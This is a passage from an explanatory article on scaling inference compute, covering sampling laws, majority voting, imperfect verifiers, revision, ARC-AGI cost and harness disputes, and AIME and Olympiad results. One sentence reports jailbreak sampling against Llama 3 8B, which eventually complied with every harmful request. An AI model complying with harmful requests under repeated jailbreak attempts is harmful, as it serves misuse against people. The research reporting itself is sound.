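where c and Γ(α) are constants, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows. This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in samples removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. With α = 0.3, it removes half of them. A smaller α means more problems with success rates close to zero, and slower progress. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law of this kind can arise only if the success rates have such a tail. The o3 preview's failure rate roughly halved with about 170 times the samples, as it would with α ≈ 0.13, although its score also depended on how OpenAI chose the answers.

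The law does not hold for every test. If a test includes problems with p = 0, coverage levels off below 100%. If it has no very hard problems, coverage rises faster than the law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues found this faster rise in attempts to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget.

Forecasts based on a model's average success rate can be badly wrong because they ignore how much that rate varies between problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would include at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from drawing some samples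 from a different model. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B would have added 5 points if their failures were independent, but it added only 1.6.

### Choosing by majority vote

If one particular wrong answer appears in 30% of samples for the earlier problem with p = 0.01, then 1,024 samples will contain about 10 right answers and 307 copies of that wrong one. A majority vote will therefore fail, although a perfect verifier would find a right answer. The vote also does worse than a single sample, which has a 1% chance of being right.

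Over a whole test, the voting score levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. Majority voting and selection by a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers, raised the score at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

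Voting can also do harm on many problems even when the average score rises. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

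On many questions where the model had a small chance of success, voting cut that chance to almost zero. It improved results on fewer questions, by as much as 70 points. Strong agreement among the samples did not reliably indicate a right answer. Where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both are small models without reasoning training, and the questions were very hard, so these rates may not carry over to stronger systems.

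A system could use further reasoning or a verifier to overrule the majority vote, but this can replace right answers with wrong ones as well as correct wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the new errors and the corrections separately, since overall accuracy shows only the difference between them.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Iyengar derived an exact formula for sampling with an imperfect verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits one accepted answer at random. The chance that a given sample is both right and accepted is a = τp, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). After k samples,

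chance of success = (a ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The ratio a ÷ s is the share of accepted answers that are right. It does not depend on k, so it is an upper limit that more sampling cannot raise. The next table uses the problem with p = 0.01 and a verifier that accepts every right answer.

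| Wrong answers accepted | Success with 6 samples | Success with 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 99.997% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 91.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.7% | 50.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The verifier's quality hardly matters at six samples but determines the result at 1,024, so a trial at a small budget can make a mediocre verifier look adequate. The ceiling is also lower for harder problems, which are the ones the extra samples are meant to solve. With the verifier in the last row, it would be 91% for a problem with p = 0.5.

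Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on programming tasks. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the measure of correctness. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. When they counted a penalty for each wrong program submitted, the best number of samples was often below 10, even if computation was free.

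Iyengar found that the tests caught a smaller share of the stronger models' mistakes, accepting 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the other result, because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. If the two models were right 10% and 90% of the time, about 12% of the weaker model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the stronger model's. A verifier's error rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for another.

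Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same extra calls added 4.8 points at 64 samples.

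False rejections lower scores most when the budget is small. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software faults, an agent solved 32.5% with one attempt and no filter. Adding a language-model verifier cut this to 25.1% because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. With many attempts, a false rejection usually only delays success until the next correct answer. Proof checkers, programs that confirm every step of a formal proof, therefore suit large budgets. They may fail to confirm some valid proofs, but they do not accept invalid ones, so extra coverage raises the score.

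Automatic grading of ordinary mathematics is less strict, because it usually compares only the final answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual grading of the solutions, and reports that extra compute raised both scores, but the automatic scores stayed higher at every number of samples.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the selection step matters on programming problems. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, and in 457 of the 500 cases at least one program was correct. When the same model read its three programs and chose one, it submitted a correct program in only 376 cases, partly because it often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program whenever that happened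 raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most of the problem's published examples gave 453, at a lower cost.

### Revision and feedback

In repeated revision, the model receives its earlier attempt and feedback on it, such as a failed test, an error message or a critique, and produces a new version. This works well when the feedback adds information the model did not have. For example, a failed test reveals an error and may indicate where it is. If the model only criticises its own answer, it may miss the mistake again or find fault with something correct.

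Yang and colleagues express the effect of one round of revision in terms of the accuracy p of the first answers, the fraction r of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the fraction d of right answers that it makes wrong.

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

Revision helps when a model's starting accuracy p is below r ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it repairs and d is the share of right answers it spoils. If r is 20% and d is 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 points, one at 80% gains nothing, and one at 90% loses 2.5 points. If these rates stayed the same over many rounds, accuracy would approach r ÷ (r + d), here 80%, from any starting point. In practice, r probably falls as the easier mistakes disappear. If feedback prevents revision from ever spoiling a right answer, this ceiling disappears, much as a perfect verifier removes the ceiling for sampling.

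The measured gains from self-criticism were small. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one round of critique and revision took DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 46 to 48 correct answers on 60 mathematics problems. One of the two added answers corrected a mistake, and the other replaced a first attempt that had returned nothing. When the model reviewed its own progress after every two steps on 160 multi-step tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, its successes fell from 78 to 55.

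Long sequences of revisions are also limited by the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Yang and colleagues left three of their five models out of the revision experiment because a full-length critique would not have fitted in the window alongside the answer. If a harness discards the model's reasoning after each call, the model may repeat work or return to an idea it has already ruled out. Keeping everything fills the window and uses more compute, because each new call has to process the whole history again.

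Suppose a task takes 30 calls and each adds 5,000 tokens. If every call rereads all the earlier text, the model processes

5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 2.175 million input tokens.

At GPT-6 Astra's prices, this costs $21.75, nearly three times the $7.50 for the 150,000 tokens the model writes. If each call instead reads a 10,000-token summary, the input costs $3, not counting the cost of writing the summaries. Providers often discount repeated input, which would narrow the difference. But a summary may omit a detail that matters later, or keep a mistaken conclusion without the reasoning that would expose it. The choice can have a large effect, as it did with the two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

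Carrying notes forward also makes it harder to separate using more compute from learning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts external memory as part of a system's state. By that definition, a harness that saves lessons from one attempt for the next is partly using more compute and partly learning.

### When to use serial or parallel compute

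Longer reasoning and revision are serial because each step depends on the ones before it, while independent samples can run in parallel. Some systems combine the two by searching over unfinished solutions. They generate several possible next steps, score them, and continue only from the most promising. This avoids using compute to finish poor attempts, but one bad score can eliminate the path to the right answer.

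Whether longer reasoning or more samples is better depends on how p, the chance that one sample solves the problem, changes with length. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem with 20,000 tokens. Two such samples give a coverage of about 2%, so one attempt of 40,000 tokens is better only if it raises the success rate above 2%. If the solution cannot fit in 20,000 tokens, p is zero at that length and only longer reasoning will help. Once p is well above zero and further length adds little, a tester with a good verifier should switch to more samples. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for longer reasoning on the grounds that, after sampling has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more compute.

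Without a verifier, serial compute tends to help more than parallel compute, because voting soon stops raising the score. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared the two at equal token budgets on three benchmarks with five open models. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat parallel majority voting in 95.6% of the configurations. This result doesn't show how serial reasoning would compare with sampling that uses a reliable checker. *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) tested small models on MATH and found that serial and parallel methods both peaked at eight model calls. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the best method depends on the model's training, the type of task and its difficulty.

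With enough hardware, a thousand parallel samples can finish almost as quickly as one, while a chain of a thousand steps has to run in order. But each parallel attempt needs its own copy of the problem, which is easy to provide for an AIME question or a program and harder for an agent whose actions send messages or alter files. Yang and colleagues therefore let their agents draft several plans but carry out only one. This lowered average success on the app tasks by more than 4 points, largely because some models failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence about the value of comparing plans.

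Using a better model may be cheaper than either kind of extra compute. In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems for 5.1 cents each with one attempt, and 52 for 17.6 cents each when it wrote three answers and chose among them. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt for 10.3 cents each. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the normal price, the three-answer method cost 8.8 cents, less than Opus, but was still less accurate.

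## Score and cost on ARC-AGI since o3

Scores on ARC-AGI have risen since the o3 preview in two ways. A model usually scores higher when its user raises the reasoning effort, which moves it along its cost-performance curve. Newer models also score higher than older ones at the same cost, which shifts the whole curve.

### One model at several effort settings

ARC Prize tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026, on ARC-AGI-2 at four effort settings. The model scored 33.0% at the lowest, for $0.35 per puzzle, and 85.0% at the highest, for $1.87. The cost rose 5.3-fold, which is 0.73 of a tenfold step:

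52 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 71 points per tenfold increase in cost

The o3 preview had gained only about 5 points per tenfold increase in cost on ARC-AGI-1. Part of the difference is that GPT-5.5's scores crossed the steep middle of the scale, while o3 started at 75.7%. A higher effort setting also lets the model reason longer in each attempt about how a puzzle's rules interact, which can raise the chance that the attempt succeeds, whereas the high-budget o3 run spent the extra money on more attempts of the same length.

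A straight line through GPT-5.5's two scores reaches 100% at about $3 per puzzle, so its gains must slow soon after the last tested point, if they have not already begun to.

### Newer models at lower cost

GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort for $0.73 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. At its lowest-scoring setting, GPT-5.5 scored more than three times as high for less than half the cost. ARC Prize tested GPT-5.5 at a range of costs that includes $0.73, so the two models can be compared at the same cost, a comparison that was missing for o1 and o3. It shows that the score achieved for a given cost rose in less than a year. Cheaper tokens do not explain the improvement, since OpenAI charged roughly twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4.

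The record on ARC-AGI-1 goes back further.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low budget | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high budget | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |

GPT-5 came within 10 points of the low-budget o3 run at a fiftieth of the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro then beat the high-budget run at about 1/390 of its cost. In 2026, newer models passed 95% for less than a dollar. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes these results as matching the previous best scores at slightly higher cost. At 97.5%, a model fails only two or three of the 100 semi-private puzzles, so extra compute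 can no longer raise ARC-AGI-1 scores by much.

Systems built for the prize competition improved just as quickly. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winner scored 24.0% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. The winning systems run offline, so they cannot call a commercial model, and the organisers strictly limit their compute. The gains therefore did not depend on large companies spending more on inference.

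### Ord's forecast of the cost

In January 2025, Toby Ord used the Forethought essay to estimate how long it would take for o3's high-budget score to become affordable. Ord put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person, so it had to fall by a factor of 1,000. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that the compute itself became about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these made costs fall about fourfold a year:

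log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5 years

Ord's best guess was that AI systems would score above 88% at human-level cost in less than six years. On this view, OpenAI had previewed the performance that would be available at that cost in 2030.

GPT-5.2 Pro achieved most of that reduction in one year. Even from Ord's starting figure of $3,000, its cost of $11.64 is a 260-fold reduction, which should have taken four years at the forecast rate. It still cost too much to count as human-level, by either Ord's $3 or the $5 that ARC Prize had paid its testers. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a cost per task that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible. A verified score above 88% for less than $5 was therefore first achieved between December 2025 and July 2026, no more than 18 months after the forecast. Ord's "less than six years" was literally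 correct, but the five-year estimate behind it was far too long.

One reason is that Ord measured the cost at the flat end of o3's curve, where a small improvement in the model saves an enormous amount of money. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than an old one at every budget. If the old model gains 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost, as o3 did, the new one can match its score for

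10^(10 ÷ 5.3) ≈ 77 times less money.

If the old model gains 71 points per tenfold increase in cost, as GPT-5.5 did on ARC-AGI-2, the same 10-point improvement reduces the cost by only 28%. The low-budget o3 run scored 75.7% for a tiny fraction of the high-budget price. A successor needed to score only about 12 points higher at that low budget to make the 1,024 samples unnecessary, so the 390-fold fall in cost does not mean that AI became 390 times more efficient in general.

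Ord's fourfold rate also came from general progress in AI, and developers may have trained their models specifically for this kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a model could generate new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model would have little left to work out during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened, whether or not the developers intended it. As evidence, it cites reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours.

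The passage shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not how much this raised its score. Training on such material moves cost from inference, where users pay for every puzzle, to training, where the developer pays once. The new cost per puzzle is real, but it may not hold for kinds of problems the model hasn't been trained on.

Most of the saving came from models using far fewer tokens, and lower token prices can account for only a small part. The high-budget o3 run generated 57 million tokens per puzzle. Even at a price as low as $10 per million output tokens, $5 buys 500,000, less than 1% as many.

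### Refinement systems

Some developers improved the trade-off between score and cost without training a new model. They ran a public model in a loop that proposes a solution, checks it and sends back the errors for revision. Knoop (2025), in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

ARC puzzles suit this method because every puzzle includes examples with known answers. In the toy puzzle from the first section, where the rule is to fill the grid with the one colour present, a model might first propose copying the top-left cell everywhere. When the harness applies this rule to the examples, the rule works on the first, whose top-left cell is a 1, but fills the second with 0s instead of 4s. The harness returns the mismatch, and the model proposes another rule.

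The check is useful, but a wrong rule can pass it. For example, the next proposal might be to fill the grid with the colour found in the left column. This rule passes all three examples, because the 1, the 4 and the 6 are all on the left, but it fails on the test grid, where the 8 is on the right. More rounds of checking cannot expose the error, since the harness has no other examples. A refinement system therefore needs a way to choose among rules that fit the examples equally well.

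Poetiq's system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, removing a third of the model's failures, but cost 38 times as much, or $31 per puzzle. That is about 15 points per tenfold increase in cost, a good return compared with o3's. Some of the gain may have come from the extra compute rather than from the system's loop of checking and revision. The same $31 would have bought 38 independent attempts by Gemini 3 Pro, and a majority vote among them might also have beaten 31%. Scores for both methods at $31 per puzzle would show how much the checking and revision added.

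Within months, GPT-5.5 scored 31 points higher than Poetiq's system at about a seventeenth of the cost, without such a harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper anticipated this pattern, noting that written-out reasoning began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3 and that OpenAI later built it into o1. A refinement system can thus be an early sign of what a later model will do cheaply, although the timing is hard to predict.

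### Near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 at first seemed out of reach at any affordable budget. When the test opened in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% for about $10,000. That is roughly $180 for each of the 55 semi-private games.

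ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why the models did so badly. Both models often noticed what a single control did without working out the rule of the game. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. It kept its wrong theory on the second level, which required understanding the click, and never recovered. GPT-5.5 more often listed several theories, sometimes including the right one, but kept reconsidering them and did not act on any.

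These looked like failures of reasoning, and Opus 4.7's probably were. OpenAI's later work suggests that GPT-5.5's indecision may also have come from the test software, which was deleting the reasoning behind the model's conclusions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its earlier reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol, the next OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games at its maximum setting. The score was a record, but OpenAI thought it was implausibly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems with the official harness.

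The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of the moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning between turns and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old material when a conversation grows too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex already used both settings.

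On the 25 public games, the changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth, so its score per output token rose about 17-fold.

Forgetting can waste many tokens. For example, suppose a model needs 4,000 tokens to work out the rules of a game and another 500 to choose each of its 100 moves.

| | Tokens written in 100 moves |
|---|---|
| Rules worked out again every turn | 100 × (4,000 + 500) = 450,000 |
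| Rules worked out once and kept | 4,000 + 100 × 500 = 54,000 |

The version that discards its reasoning between turns generates more than eight times as much text as the version that keeps it. It may also play worse, because the model can form a different theory on each turn and abandon a plan halfway. Keeping the reasoning makes the input to each call longer, but compaction limits the increase.

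Many reports compared the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which is for the semi-private games. OpenAI's experiment used the public games, so the right baseline is 13.3%, and the gain is threefold rather than fivefold. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5 has the same problem, because Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private games and the official harness. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, about 10 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

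### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize defended its plain harness in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, arguing that a general intelligence should not need outside help designed for a particular task. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried these on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. The foundation concluded that such scores partly measure the human ingenuity that went into the harness.

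OpenAI's two settings do not fit that description well, since they contain no knowledge of the games and OpenAI developed them for ordinary products. François Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruling out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer could use. He added that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even, but that this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

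ARC Prize's common setup, which it had defended as the fairest way to compare companies, discarded hidden reasoning and so put models trained to rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage. By September 2026, ARC Prize had adopted two official conditions for ARC-AGI-3: the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's features for managing a long conversation.

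### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games on 3 September 2026. They were the first to show the full size of the difference.

| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
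| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In both harnesses, higher effort cost less. ARC Prize attributes this to the model needing fewer actions, and so fewer calls, when it thought harder about each one. Failed attempts also add to the cost because they continue up to the action limit. On a level that takes a person 40 actions, ARC Prize stops a model that hasn't found the solution after 200. A model that thinks three times as long per action but finishes in 35 actions uses about half as much compute, since 3 × 35 = 105. So on an interactive test, the effort setting does not determine the total cost, and a chart of score against cost can slope downwards.

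With the adapter, Astra scored nearly 100% at every effort setting in the table. The differences between those four scores are too small to interpret, since one game is worth 1.8 points and ARC Prize ran each setting once. In the Standard harness, raising effort from medium to high added 16.2 points, but the next step added only 4.5 and the last 3.4. An evaluator with only the Standard results might conclude that Astra was approaching a plateau in the sixties.

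Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This setting leaves little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain there probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. In the Standard harness, more reasoning per move did not make up for losing that history.

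Some of the extra cost in the Standard harness came from tokens that Astra didn't need to solve the games. According to Constantin, ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, and found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The Standard harness also kept Astra from solving some games that it solved with the adapter.

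Constantin also corrected a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement for successive models.

### Other models and harnesses

Newer models have narrowed the gap without closing it. Faisal gives the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026.

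| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

Claude Fable 5.2's score shows that the Standard harness does not by itself cap scores at 60% or 70%. The plateau that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to be approaching came from combining that model with that harness. The penalty also varies, from 30 points for Astra to 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

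Outside developers have found similar gains. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with the official 30.2%. The harness keeps the full history in a log outside the conversation. The model plans several actions, and the software checks them, carries them out and logs the results for the next round. In the research behind this design, looking up only the relevant parts of the log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 prize competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. The competition used different games, but the result suggests that a good score on this kind of task need not cost tens of thousands of dollars.

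Scores also rose from 0.50% to 81.2% under the official harness in about nine months, so harnesses do not explain the whole rise. Training aimed at this kind of game may have contributed. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, found that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less usual way. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated failure, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. The evidence in The Decoder supports a general improvement, but a smaller one than one would infer from the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

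### What a $10,000 limit leaves out

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra result in the table above, including the 99.9% score, exceeds that limit. The limit allows about $180 per game, and the cheapest Astra run cost $315 per game. ARC Prize has published these results anyway, but a spending limit could keep results like these out of the public record.

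On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a $10,000 cost limit mostly hides the expensive end of each curve. It excluded o3's high-budget run, which had the highest score at the time. When a curve stops just below the limit, readers cannot tell whether spending more would have raised the score.

On ARC-AGI-3, a cost limit can instead exclude the weaker results, because failure is expensive there. Astra's most expensive run in the table also had its lowest score. A $30,000 limit would keep its 62.7% in the Standard harness but remove the three lower scores, making the model appear to do well regardless of the setting.

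Technical failures also cause missing results in expensive runs. ARC Prize reports that timeouts are more common at high effort, where the released o3 returned answers to only 15 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and o4-mini to only 11. ARC Prize's leaderboard counts missing answers as wrong. Two of o4-mini's answers were right, which is 18% of those it returned but less than 2% of the test.

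## Inference compute in competition mathematics

The first widely seen chart of score against inference compute used competition mathematics. OpenAI published it in September 2024, three months before the o3 preview, when it announced o1. The chart plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and ARC Prize described the pattern as a linear gain in accuracy for an exponential increase in compute. Every point showed single-attempt accuracy, so the gain came from longer reasoning rather than from choosing among samples.

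OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axis. Readers could see that accuracy rose, but not what any point cost, where the released model sat on the line, or whether a customer could afford the top end. They also could not compare the line with another company's. OpenAI showed a similar chart for training compute, but a comment on *o1 a technical primer* warned that the two axes probably cover very different amounts. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training once, but nowhere near that much on each question. The similarity between the lines therefore does not show that a dollar of inference achieves as much as a dollar of training.

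### What o1's three scores measure

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* also gives 2024 AIME scores for GPT-4o and for three ways of using o1.

| Model and selection rule | Samples per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 1 | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 1 | 74% |
| o1, most common answer | 64 | 83% |
| o1, answer ranked highest by a learned scorer | 1,000 | 93% |

A user who asks o1 each question once can expect 74% accuracy. Reaching 83% requires 64 times as much compute but no verifier. To reach 93%, a model trained to score answers picked one of 1,000 samples for each question. At least 93% of the questions must therefore have had a correct answer among their samples.

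Going from one sample to a 64-sample vote added

9 ÷ log₁₀(64) ≈ 5 points per tenfold increase in compute,

close to what the o3 preview later gained on ARC-AGI-1. The last 10 points are harder to interpret, because OpenAI changed the selection rule at the same time as it increased the number of samples about 16-fold. A 1,000-sample vote, or a 64-sample score with the learned scorer, would have separated the two effects.

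The 2024 questions were also public before o1 came out. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 questions than this comparison predicted, probably because those questions were in their training data. A model needs little reasoning to recall an answer, so prior exposure can make scores at the low-compute end of a curve higher than they would be on new questions.

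### AIME after 2024

Within a year, models at ordinary settings were scoring higher with one answer per question than o1 had with 64 samples. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times on the 2025 competition papers and averaged the results, without voting. The costs below are for one run through a competition of 30 to 40 questions, averaged over AIME and three similar contests.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Average cost of one run |
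|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 95.0% | $4.83 |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | $7.56 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.8% | $0.18 |
| GPT OSS 120B, high effort | 90.0% | $0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | $9.09 |

The most expensive model in the table had the lowest score, about level with the top 1% of human entrants at 84.4%. Grok 4 Fast matched Grok 4's score at one-fortieth of the cost. GPT-5 scored 95% at about 15 cents per question, which left room to gain only 1.5 of the 30 questions.

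By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 97% on that year's AIME, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project. The score is based on four runs of 30 questions, or 120 answers, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. A budget a thousand times larger could add one question at most, which is too small a gain for the test to detect reliably. The paper concludes that AIME no longer separates the strongest models, though it remains useful for smaller ones.

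To get a harder test, the MathArena team searched the 2025 competitions for questions that four leading models had each failed on all four attempts. It found twelve, which it named Apex. By the following May, the best score on Apex was 80%. Models initially score near zero on questions selected this way, which leaves room to measure the effect of inference budgets, but on Apex most of that room was gone in less than a year.

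### The gold-level scores of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems. Both models earned 35 of the 42 points. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) describes these as the first gold-level scores by AI systems.

DeepMind's result has somewhat firmer standing than OpenAI's, because DeepMind entered officially and the Olympiad's own graders marked its proofs. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not enter and tested its model on the published problems. Three former Olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, according to GDN Online. The Olympiad's president called DeepMind's solutions clear and mostly easy to follow, while one reader quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* found OpenAI's version of one proof impenetrable.

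Both models worked within the contestants' time limit. DeepMind's 2024 system had taken two to three days to solve four problems, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, and human experts had first translated the problems into a formal language. The 2025 model, Gemini Deep Think, read the problems in English and explored several possible solutions at once before settling on an answer. DeepMind calls this "parallel thinking", according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*.

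A time limit therefore puts very little limit on compute. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. In one session of four and a half hours it can write

100 × 4.5 × 3,600 = 1.62 million tokens,

which would cost $81 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. A thousand copies working side by side would finish at the same moment and cost $81,000. Neither company published the number of parallel attempts, the tokens or the cost, so the 35 points cannot go on a cost-performance curve. DeepMind had also given its model a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad problems, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the score came from these.

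### Public models on the same problems

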